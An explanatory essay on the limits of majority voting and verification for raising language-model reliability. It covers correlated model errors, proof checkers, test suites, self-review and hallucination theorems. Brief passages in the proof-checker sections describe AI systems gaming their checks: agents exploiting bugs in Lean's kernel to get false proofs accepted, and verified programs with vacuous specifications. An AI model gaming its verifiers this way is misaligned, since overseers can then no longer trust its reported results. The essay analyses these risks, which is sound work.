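The researchers chose a model by testing candidates on a sample of the task's steps and estimating what the whole task would cost with each. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors. But gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, had by far the lowest expected cost, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. At its error rate, k = 3 was enough for a 95 per cent chance of success. The run took over 3.1 million calls because each move required at least three answers.

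Before counting votes, the software also rejected any response that reached 750 tokens or broke the required format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Roughly one in 1,000 responses under about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer ones. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been at most one or two such moves. There were many more when the software used a high token limit and repaired bad formatting.

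The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. But one move took 18 rounds, which would almost never happen at the average error rate. Meyerson and colleagues report that a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest "for no apparent reason", and warn that a single such step can make a long task fail.

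The prompt already contained a method that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, so the model only had to apply it. People had defined in advance what counted as a step, every step had one right answer, and software could compare answers exactly. Because the researchers knew the correct move at every point, they could also estimate error rates beforehand. They accept that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say the experiment tests execution separately from insight.

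In a more general version, models split the task themselves and voted on how to split it. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but it is an open question whether most important problems can be broken into such easy steps.

### When the likeliest answer is wrong

The million-step run succeeded because no wrong answer was more likely than the correct one at any step. One exception would probably have ruined it. Suppose a model is 99 per cent accurate on all but one of a million steps, and on that step it gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent. With k = 4, its chance of finishing without an error is 16 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if that step were like the others. Raising k to 10 makes errors less likely on every other step, but lowers the chance of finishing without an error to 1.7 per cent.

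The same thing happens with separate questions. Suppose a model has a 0.95 probability of answering each question correctly on 90 per cent of a test, and a 0.2 probability on the harder 10 per cent. Its success rate on single attempts is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5 per cent. If all the remaining votes on each hard question go to the same wrong answer, voting has the following effect.

| Votes per question | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
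|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 90.5% |
| 9 | 99.997% | 2.0% | 90.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The success rate peaks at five votes, then falls back to 90 per cent, the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most likely one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the *modal ceiling*, after the mode, the most common value in a set. They conclude that a vote usually settles within a few dozen samples, and more sampling then only adds cost. They also found that repeated attempts at the same question are close to independent, so the theorem's assumption of independent samples holds fairly well for a single model. Its assumption of a positive margin is the one that fails.

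A low success rate doesn't always mean a negative margin. If the wrong answers to the hard questions were spread evenly over ten alternatives, each would get 8 per cent of the votes, and the correct answer would win with 20 per cent. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains, this is why voting can succeed on open-ended problems that a model usually gets wrong. Voting is likely to fail if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

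Such answers are common on difficult questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, summarises two other studies from the same year that used GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In one, by Ding, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 per cent of the time when more than 80 per cent of its samples agreed. That figure is approximate because it came from students' runs that did not record the exact model version. In the other, by Bahuguna, voting made a correct answer less likely on 57 per cent of the problems for one model and 66 per cent for another.

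Althoubi then measured how reasoning before answering affects repeated mistakes. Qwen3 can run with its reasoning switched on or off, so the experiment could compare the same model in both modes. It covered two sizes of Qwen3 and five sets of questions, with eight answers per question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 per cent.

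This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37 to 14 per cent. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not. Voting can only bring the success rate closer to its ceiling, which a better model raises by turning hard questions into easy ones.

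Giving more weight to confident answers did not help either. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five sets of questions. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models can outvote one another's wrong answers only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how much models' mistakes differ, using the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

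Among 71 models on Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing weak voters with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

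Faulty questions, as well as shared training, can make models appear to share errors. Bad wording can mislead every model, and a mistake in the answer key makes correct answers look wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a test called MMLU-Pro. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Faulty questions could account for some of these cases, but voting can't help in any of them because no model chose the answer marked correct.

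Newer models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

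The paper's conclusion that "majority voting does not help" is too strong. The vote was 84 per cent accurate, nearly ten percentage points above the 15 models' average of about 75 per cent. It lost to the best model partly because it counted all votes equally, including those of the weakest model, which was 58 per cent accurate. But 15 independent voters with 75 per cent accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. Most of the gap between 84 and 98 per cent must come from models failing on the same questions.

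Researchers often measure this loss by the number of *effective votes*. If r is the correlation between two voters' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, n voters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. This number never exceeds 1/r, however large n is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, and found that their nine votes were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones. Established methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct labels.

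*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about shares. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time, but it was actually right 59.9 per cent of the time, about the same as one model. Share prices are an especially hard test, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecast wrong at once.

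Adding more models to a vote can't eliminate errors if the models' failures remain correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of voters. It assumes that each model has a hidden score, partly common to all the models, that determines whether it fails. If each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, however many models are added.

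### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim that voting between models can reach the standard of Six Sigma, an industrial quality-control method that aims for no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system, from the company Lyzr, splits a job such as checking an invoice into small actions and runs each action five times on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. It groups answers that have similar meanings and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is too close, it adds more runs, up to 13.

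The claim rests on a formula that assumes voters err independently. If each of n voters is wrong with probability p, the chance that most of them are wrong is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j) over every j above n/2. If p is 5 per cent, five voters reach a wrong majority about 1,160 times per million. The paper gives 3.4 per million for 13 voters, but the formula gives about 1.0.

The paper presents 3.4 defects per million as the result of an evaluation on three kinds of business task, but according to its appendix, the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". The rates are therefore predictions that assume independence, so they can't be evidence for it.

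Patel and colleagues measured the correlation between errors as 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 after they made the sampling more random, and 0.08 between different families of models. They also derived a limit on the error rate when errors are correlated. If r is the correlation and P is the error rate that the formula gives for independent voters, the system is wrong with probability at most

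(1 − r) × P + r × p

This treats the voters as all succeeding or failing together in a fraction r of cases and as independent in the rest. With r at 0.08 and p at 5 per cent, the limit is about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the Six Sigma standard. The paper's conclusion that its design can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99 comes from a mistake in rearranging the inequality. Thirteen voters would be sure to meet the standard only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

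That limit is a worst case, so the real error rate could be lower. *Unanimously Bullish* makes the milder assumption that the chance of an error varies smoothly from one question to the next. With the same correlation of 0.08, at least seven of the 13 voters would then be wrong in about 1,900 cases per million. Some of those votes would still produce the right answer if the wrong voters chose different answers, as Patel and colleagues assume they usually do. But on Colombian law, models that were wrong usually chose the same option.

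The paper's results also suggest that errors cluster. If five voters each had an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the vote would split three to two, or worse, on about 2.3 per cent of actions, but the system asked for extra runs on about 11 per cent. Some of these splits may have occurred because the software failed to group correct answers together, but the simplest explanation is that some actions were much harder than others. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share. Their design may well reduce errors substantially, but the evidence does not support a rate of 3.4 per million.

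### Finer steps, varied prompts and mixed models

Supporters of voting have three main replies to the problem of shared errors. One is to divide the work into smaller steps. A smaller step is usually easier, so its margin is larger, and a vote after each step stops mistakes from spreading. This worked well in the Towers of Hanoi run, where the difficulty lay in repeating a simple step many times. It does not help when the model lacks a fact or misunderstands a rule, because one of the smaller steps will still depend on that fact or rule. For example, a model that is wrong about which Colombian court hears a case will still be wrong when asked only that question.

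Splitting a task may also bring little benefit without voting or checking. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used the previous answer. It got the final answer right on 65 chains when it solved each chain in a single call, and on 67 when it was given one problem at a time, along with all the earlier work. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

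Varying the prompt is a more direct remedy for errors that depend on wording. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question between samples, so that one unlucky wording can't affect every vote. Whether this works depends on the margin under each wording, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong answer. If the software picks a wording at random for each sample, the overall margin is the average of these margins. Suppose that one wording favours the wrong answer by 20 percentage points and three others favour the correct answer by 30. The correct answer then leads by 17.5 points on average, and with enough votes it will beat the wrong one. If most wordings favour the same wrong answer, varying them won't correct the error.

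*DIANOIA* (2026) gave each copy of a model a different role, such as a minimalist, a sceptic or an explorer. The correlation between their successes was about −0.15, so when one failed, another was slightly more likely than usual to succeed. But the system ran the code that the copies had written and used the results, instead of choosing among the answers by voting.

Voting is difficult to apply to code, according to the same paper, because two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the votes for a correct solution split. Voting over five samples raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and by half a point on a test of calling software functions. The Towers of Hanoi did not have this problem, because each correct move could be written in only one way.

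Mixing models changes the margin in the same way as mixing prompts. A panel can correct one model's peculiar mistake if enough of the others favour the right answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of mixed panels were weakly enough correlated for voting to work in practice, mainly in tasks where a model chooses from a fixed set of labels. This fits the evidence of shared errors, since voting can help without making errors arbitrarily rare. Measured correlations range from 0.08 in Lyzr's business tasks to 0.96 in the share predictions, so a panel's value has to be measured on the task it will do.

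Voting in a mixed panel also discards many correct answers. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, about 14 percentage points more than the majority vote. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses among four options. To use the rest, a system would need a way to recognise a correct answer that most of the models did not give.

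## How far can checking the answers raise reliability?

A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. With a good verifier, a system can keep a correct answer that a vote would discard, and can try again when an answer fails. But retrying can't remove the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, however many attempts the model makes, so the verifier limits how reliable the system can become.

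### Retrying until an answer passes

The model proposes an answer, the verifier tests it, and the software either keeps it or has the model try again. On a long task, the software can do this after every step and build only on steps that passed. If a model gets each of 100 dependent steps right 90 per cent of the time, only about one complete run in 38,000 is free of errors without checks. With a perfect check after every step, the model needs an average of about 111 single-step attempts to complete all 100 correctly.

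Real verifiers make mistakes, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on this procedure's reliability when they do, in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* Suppose the verifier rejects each attempt at a step with probability ρ, and a share α of the attempts it accepts are wrong. The software allows R attempts per step and abandons the task if the verifier rejects them all.

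1. The chance that the verifier rejects all R attempts is ρ^R.
2. If it accepts one, that attempt is right with probability 1 − α. This is equally true of the first attempt and the fiftieth, because rejected attempts change nothing.
3. The step therefore succeeds with probability (1 − ρ^R)(1 − α), and a chain of N steps succeeds with probability [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

If ρ and α are upper limits rather than exact values, the last expression is the lowest possible success rate. Attempts at the same step have to be independent, but steps can depend on one another. A system that later repairs a wrong step it accepted may do better.

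As R grows, ρ^R approaches zero and the expression approaches (1 − α)^N. This is the compounding formula for long reasoning, with α in place of the step error rate. With unlimited retries and 100 steps, about 90 per cent of chains are correct if 0.1 per cent of accepted steps are wrong, and about 37 per cent if 1 per cent are wrong. For 99 per cent of chains to be correct, at most about one accepted step in 10,000 can be wrong.

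If the software runs out of attempts, it stops and the user knows that the task has failed, but nobody notices when the verifier accepts a wrong step. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the verifier rejects half of all attempts, 0.02 per cent of accepted steps are wrong, and the software allows 12 attempts at each of 100 steps. At least 95.6 per cent of chains succeed, using fewer than 200 attempts on average. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate to 98 per cent by removing the visible failures, but the other 2 per cent of chains would still contain undetected errors.

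The share of accepted answers that are wrong is not the same as the *false acceptance rate*, the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer. It also depends on how many wrong answers the model produces. If the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, then

α = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p)

The table applies this to a verifier that accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers.

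| Model's success rate per step | Accepted steps that are wrong | 100-step chains that come out right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.99% | 37% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.02% |

A verifier that works well with a strong model can be nearly useless with a weak one. If the model can't solve a step at all, every answer the verifier accepts is wrong.

Even a perfect verifier can pick out a correct answer only if the model has produced one. Liu and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems in base 7 and let them try each one 32 times. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 added three-digit numbers correctly on 8 per cent of first attempts, but got 98 per cent of the problems right at least once. It never correctly multiplied numbers of seven or more digits.

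### Proof checkers

Of the common verifiers, proof checkers accept the smallest share of wrong answers, followed by test suites, other models, and finally the model that wrote the answer. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Its *kernel*, a small program, confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The same method can prove facts about software, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory.

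Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he wrote, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each of those theorems were an unchecked step with the same chance of error, a 99 per cent chance of a correct proof would require an error rate of about one in three million per step. Claude did not have to be that reliable, because Lean's kernel rejected its invalid proofs.

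Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up, applied the method to ordinary software in October 2026. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved the expected results of 239 such tests across 123 open-source libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Each proof guarantees that the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries.

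The work took a few weeks. Claude could not prove every target, and Anthropic published the formal statements of the unproved ones. A missing proof is a visible failure, so it doesn't mislead anyone.

The guarantee covers only programs that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A library could still return a wrong result without crashing, or fail when another program uses it in a different way. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He also explains that proofs about compiled programs remove the need to trust the compiler. But people still have to trust the models of the processor and Linux.

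The part that reviewers must trust can be small compared with the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so a reviewer can concentrate on those 26,000 lines, where an error could make a valid proof worthless.

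### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A kernel can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is the one somebody wanted. For example, a programmer may want a function that returns the largest number in a list, but specify only that the result must not be negative. A function that always returns 0 meets this specification, so the verifier accepts it, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

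Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this example and measure how often similar problems occur. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, following another group's method. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs did not formally state what the output should be. The verifier had confirmed more basic facts about them, such as that they would finish running. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance as a score, since the original method did not require such statements.

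Their own system required every program to refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of problems in the language Rust, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from faulty tests or from the conversion into Rust. But if 11.5 per cent of accepted components are wrong, a task that needs ten of them will succeed only about 29 per cent of the time.

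The same gap appears in research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, the post adds that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "comes with Lean code" to mean "fully checked".

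Even when the Lean statement faithfully expresses the intended theorem, the written proof remains unchecked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. The theorem that Lean checked is still proved, because any valid proof of a statement establishes it. But someone who relies on the written proof, for instance to reuse one of its steps, gets no assurance from Lean.

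Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still read one formal statement carefully and decide whether it is right. Verification then depends partly on a person's judgement, but that person checks a text far shorter than the proof.

### Can the proof checker be wrong?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which failed to check part of certain definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The fault was in the program, not in the logic that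 Lean implements, and the developers released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

Independent checkers can catch such errors for the same reason that independent voters can. But a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another language, also accepted the disproof because of a different bug, which its developers had just fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Checkers can therefore share errors much as models do, although the false proof got past both Lean and nanoda because of two unrelated bugs.

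Lean 4.35, released in October, comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all on the same proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run, so there is also a Rust version, which uses a different compiler.

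These bugs also show that describing a verifier by a fixed false acceptance rate can be misleading. A bug that accidental errors would trigger once in a billion proofs is easy to miss in testing, but a model that searches for anything the checker will accept can find it much sooner. De Moura calls AI agents "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in Lean. The danger is greatest when the statement to be proved is false, since exploiting a bug is then the only way to get a proof accepted.

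### Test suites

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a faulty program passes if none of those inputs triggers the fault. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests. It would take about 4,600 random tests to have a 99 per cent chance of catching the fault. Good testers choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble, which helps them catch the kinds of fault they anticipate.

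*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines what repeated sampling can achieve when the verifier is imperfect. Stroebl and colleagues argued that a system can't rely on generating programs until one is correct, even though earlier work had found that the share of problems solved at least once keeps rising with the number of samples. Their reason was that unit tests, like models used as judges, let some wrong solutions through, and the system stops at the first solution that passes, right or wrong.

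More retries can even do harm. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and each of its wrong programs has a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests. One attempt will usually fail the tests, and the user will know that the problem is unsolved. After 20 attempts, there is a 64 per cent chance that a wrong program has passed, and the user may then believe that the problem is solved.

A proof covers inputs that no tester thought of, while a test can expose an incorrect specification, as the hidden tests did in Vempaty and colleagues' work. Requiring a program to pass both can therefore catch errors that either check alone would miss.

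### Other models as reviewers

A model can review work that has no tests or formal specification. To measure how well it does this, researchers need to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real errors. False alarms are much easier to measure. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search open-source software for security flaws, and experts, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the findings it had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real flaws and 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

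This is good evidence that the model's warnings are worth reading. But we can learn little from it about the share of flaws that Mythos Preview missed, because nobody has a full list of them. The missed flaws determine how far a user can trust code the model has approved. Category, a company that works on blockchain software, reports that formal verification found bugs that leading models had missed. The main property it proved is that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees when it runs. Category doesn't report how often models miss bugs in general, but the case shows that approval by a strong reviewer is weaker evidence than a proof.

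Asking the reviewer several times helps if its mistakes vary. Liu and colleagues show that when checks err independently, taking the majority result of repeated checks can make accepted errors rare enough for a long chain of reasoning, while total computation grows only slightly faster than the chain's length. But a reviewer that misunderstands the problem will usually approve the same wrong answer every time. Using a different model as the reviewer reduces this risk but does not remove it, because different models often choose the same wrong answer.

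### Can a model check its own work?

Self-checking works best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model that has solved an equation can substitute the solution back in, and if it made an algebra mistake, the two sides won't match. A mistake based on false information is harder to catch, because the model may rely on the same information when it checks. If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, approves all its correct answers and catches one mistake in five, about 4 per cent of the answers it approves will still be wrong.

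*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models apply a concept the same way when they write an answer and when they judge it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer the rewritten question. In another, it gave an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was valid. The study covered 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

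The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Average agreement was 0.89 for valid examples but 0.60 when models listed several examples and then judged them. Results on the "none of the above" test varied widely, from 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, with large uncertainties of about 0.15 either way. Accuracy on the original questions did not explain the differences between models.

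A model's review is hard to interpret if its self-consistency score is low. The model may reject a sound answer because it now applies a different standard, or approve a bad one because it has dropped a requirement. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether it helps to choose the model that agrees with itself most, using medical cases in which doctors had confirmed mistakes by AI models. Models with higher self-consistency repeated more of those mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for their scores on ordinary tests.

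One possible explanation is that a model with a firm but wrong idea applies it both when it answers and when it checks. The result shows that a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence that an answer is right. Because it is a correlation across ten models in one field, it does not show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe. Self-checking also did not fully prevent self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

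Self-checking becomes much more dependable when the model uses something outside itself, such as a calculator or a test it can run. How often it accepts a wrong answer then depends mainly on the external check. The model may still choose the wrong check, for instance by writing tests that repeat its own misreading of the task.

### Which kinds of reasoning have a strong verifier?

Mathematics has the strongest verifiers, provided someone has written the statement in a formal language and confirmed that it means what was intended. Some answers outside formal mathematics are also easy to check completely, such as a timetable that must avoid clashes or the factors of a large number. Some software requirements can also be stated precisely enough to check, such as that a program never crashes on an input under 64 MB or that every accepted transaction can pay its fees.

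Much of what people want from software is less precise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. For example, an online shop that lets a customer use the same voucher twice does not crash, so a tool that looks for crashes misses the bug. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Because the reviewer in these cases is a model, it is uncertain which bugs it misses. Once someone has written the rule down, however, a test or a proof can check whether the program follows it.

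Medical advice, legal judgement and business plans seldom have a complete set of rules. Parts of them can still have strong checks, such as the arithmetic in a budget or the maximum dose of a drug, but a correct calculation does not make the plan a good one. Keles makes a similar distinction within software, comparing a database to a car's engine, whose behaviour engineers can specify and check, and a user interface to the seat, which has to suit the person sitting in it and has no formula for correctness.

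## Do theorems show that some errors can never be removed?

Reliability depends heavily on the model itself when no strong verifier exists. Theorems about model errors are correct, but none of them sets a minimum error rate for reasoning on the questions people actually ask, although some researchers and journalists have cited them as proof that models will always make mistakes. Some theorems cover the worst case among all possible questions, some cover facts that a model cannot work out, and others cover what a model can compute before it writes anything. Much of this research is about *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements, although the papers define the word differently.

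### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that takes any text, always finishes and returns another text. They assume that a function f gives the one correct answer to every input. They say a model hallucinates if it disagrees with f on at least one input, however much it has been trained.

Their proof uses a *diagonal argument*, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

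1. List all the models of some kind, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. The list could include every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
2. List all possible inputs.
3. Choose f so that its answer to the first input differs from the first model's answer, its answer to the second input differs from the second model's, and so on.

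Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If f's answer to each input also differs from the answers of all the earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, after the models' answers are fixed, so f need not resemble any subject that people care about. A program that adds whole numbers correctly could be on the list of models. It would disagree with f somewhere, but its sums would all still be right, because f would not be addition. The theorem therefore rules out a single model that can learn every computable function from examples, but not a model that is always right about arithmetic. Xu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, because their formal world is part of the real one, no real model can be free of hallucinations.

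They also list specific problems that take too long for any polynomial-time model to solve. One is writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 60 there are more than a billion billion strings. Another is deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. This takes too long in general if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. These limits apply to reasoning, but they apply equally to people and ordinary computers, and small cases of the same problems can be easy.

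Xu and colleagues accept that their general theorem does not cover a model that gets information about f from a database or calculator as well as from examples. The model and calculator together are still a program, so someone could construct a new f that the pair gets wrong, but the calculator's arithmetic would remain correct.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suppose a model answers every question of up to 10,000 words correctly and every longer question wrongly. It is wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but if only one in a million of the questions it receives is over 10,000 words, its error rate is one in a million.

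Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this reply precise in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by proving that, for one fixed set of correct answers, every possible model gets infinitely many inputs wrong. They then prove that the probability of an error can still be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. Both results can be true because the questions a model gets wrong, though infinite in number, can be ones that people are unlikely to ask.

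The positive theorem does not give a practical way to reach low error rates, however. It assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another. If answers follow no pattern, a model can't work out the ones it has not seen, so its training data would have to include nearly every question likely to come up. Real reasoning does have patterns, so people can learn addition without seeing every possible sum. Suzuki and colleagues show that the diagonal argument does not prevent very low error rates, but they do not show how much data a real model would need to reach them.

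### What abstention can and can't avoid

Some kinds of yes-or-no questions are *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer every question of that kind correctly. The best-known example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. A model that must answer every such question will sometimes be wrong, but one that may abstain can avoid errors by never answering. Imamura (2026) therefore asks in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* how many questions a model can answer without making a mistake.

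A formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication can prove some statements, refute others, and do neither for the rest. Logicians showed in the 1950s that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. An error-free model must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or refute.

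A program that can run forever can avoid this limit by searching through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves or refutes the statement. If no such proof exists, it never stops. A model that publishes only what a proof checker accepts works similarly, except that if it finds no such proof, it eventually stops and leaves the statement unsettled.

The theorem applies to reasoning, but Imamura points out that it gives no error rates and does not apply to every branch of mathematics. For example, a program can determine whether any statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is true. In the worst case, the time this takes grows doubly exponentially with the statement's length, so some answers may take too long to compute in practice.

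### Facts that appear only once

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then adjusts its behaviour, for example by rewarding helpful or correct answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied how pretraining affects a model's handling of arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Such a fact can't be inferred from other facts, so a model can only guess it if it wasn't in the training text.

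Their proof builds on a method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the facts in a training set appear exactly once, about 20 per cent of the facts in further text of the same kind will be new.

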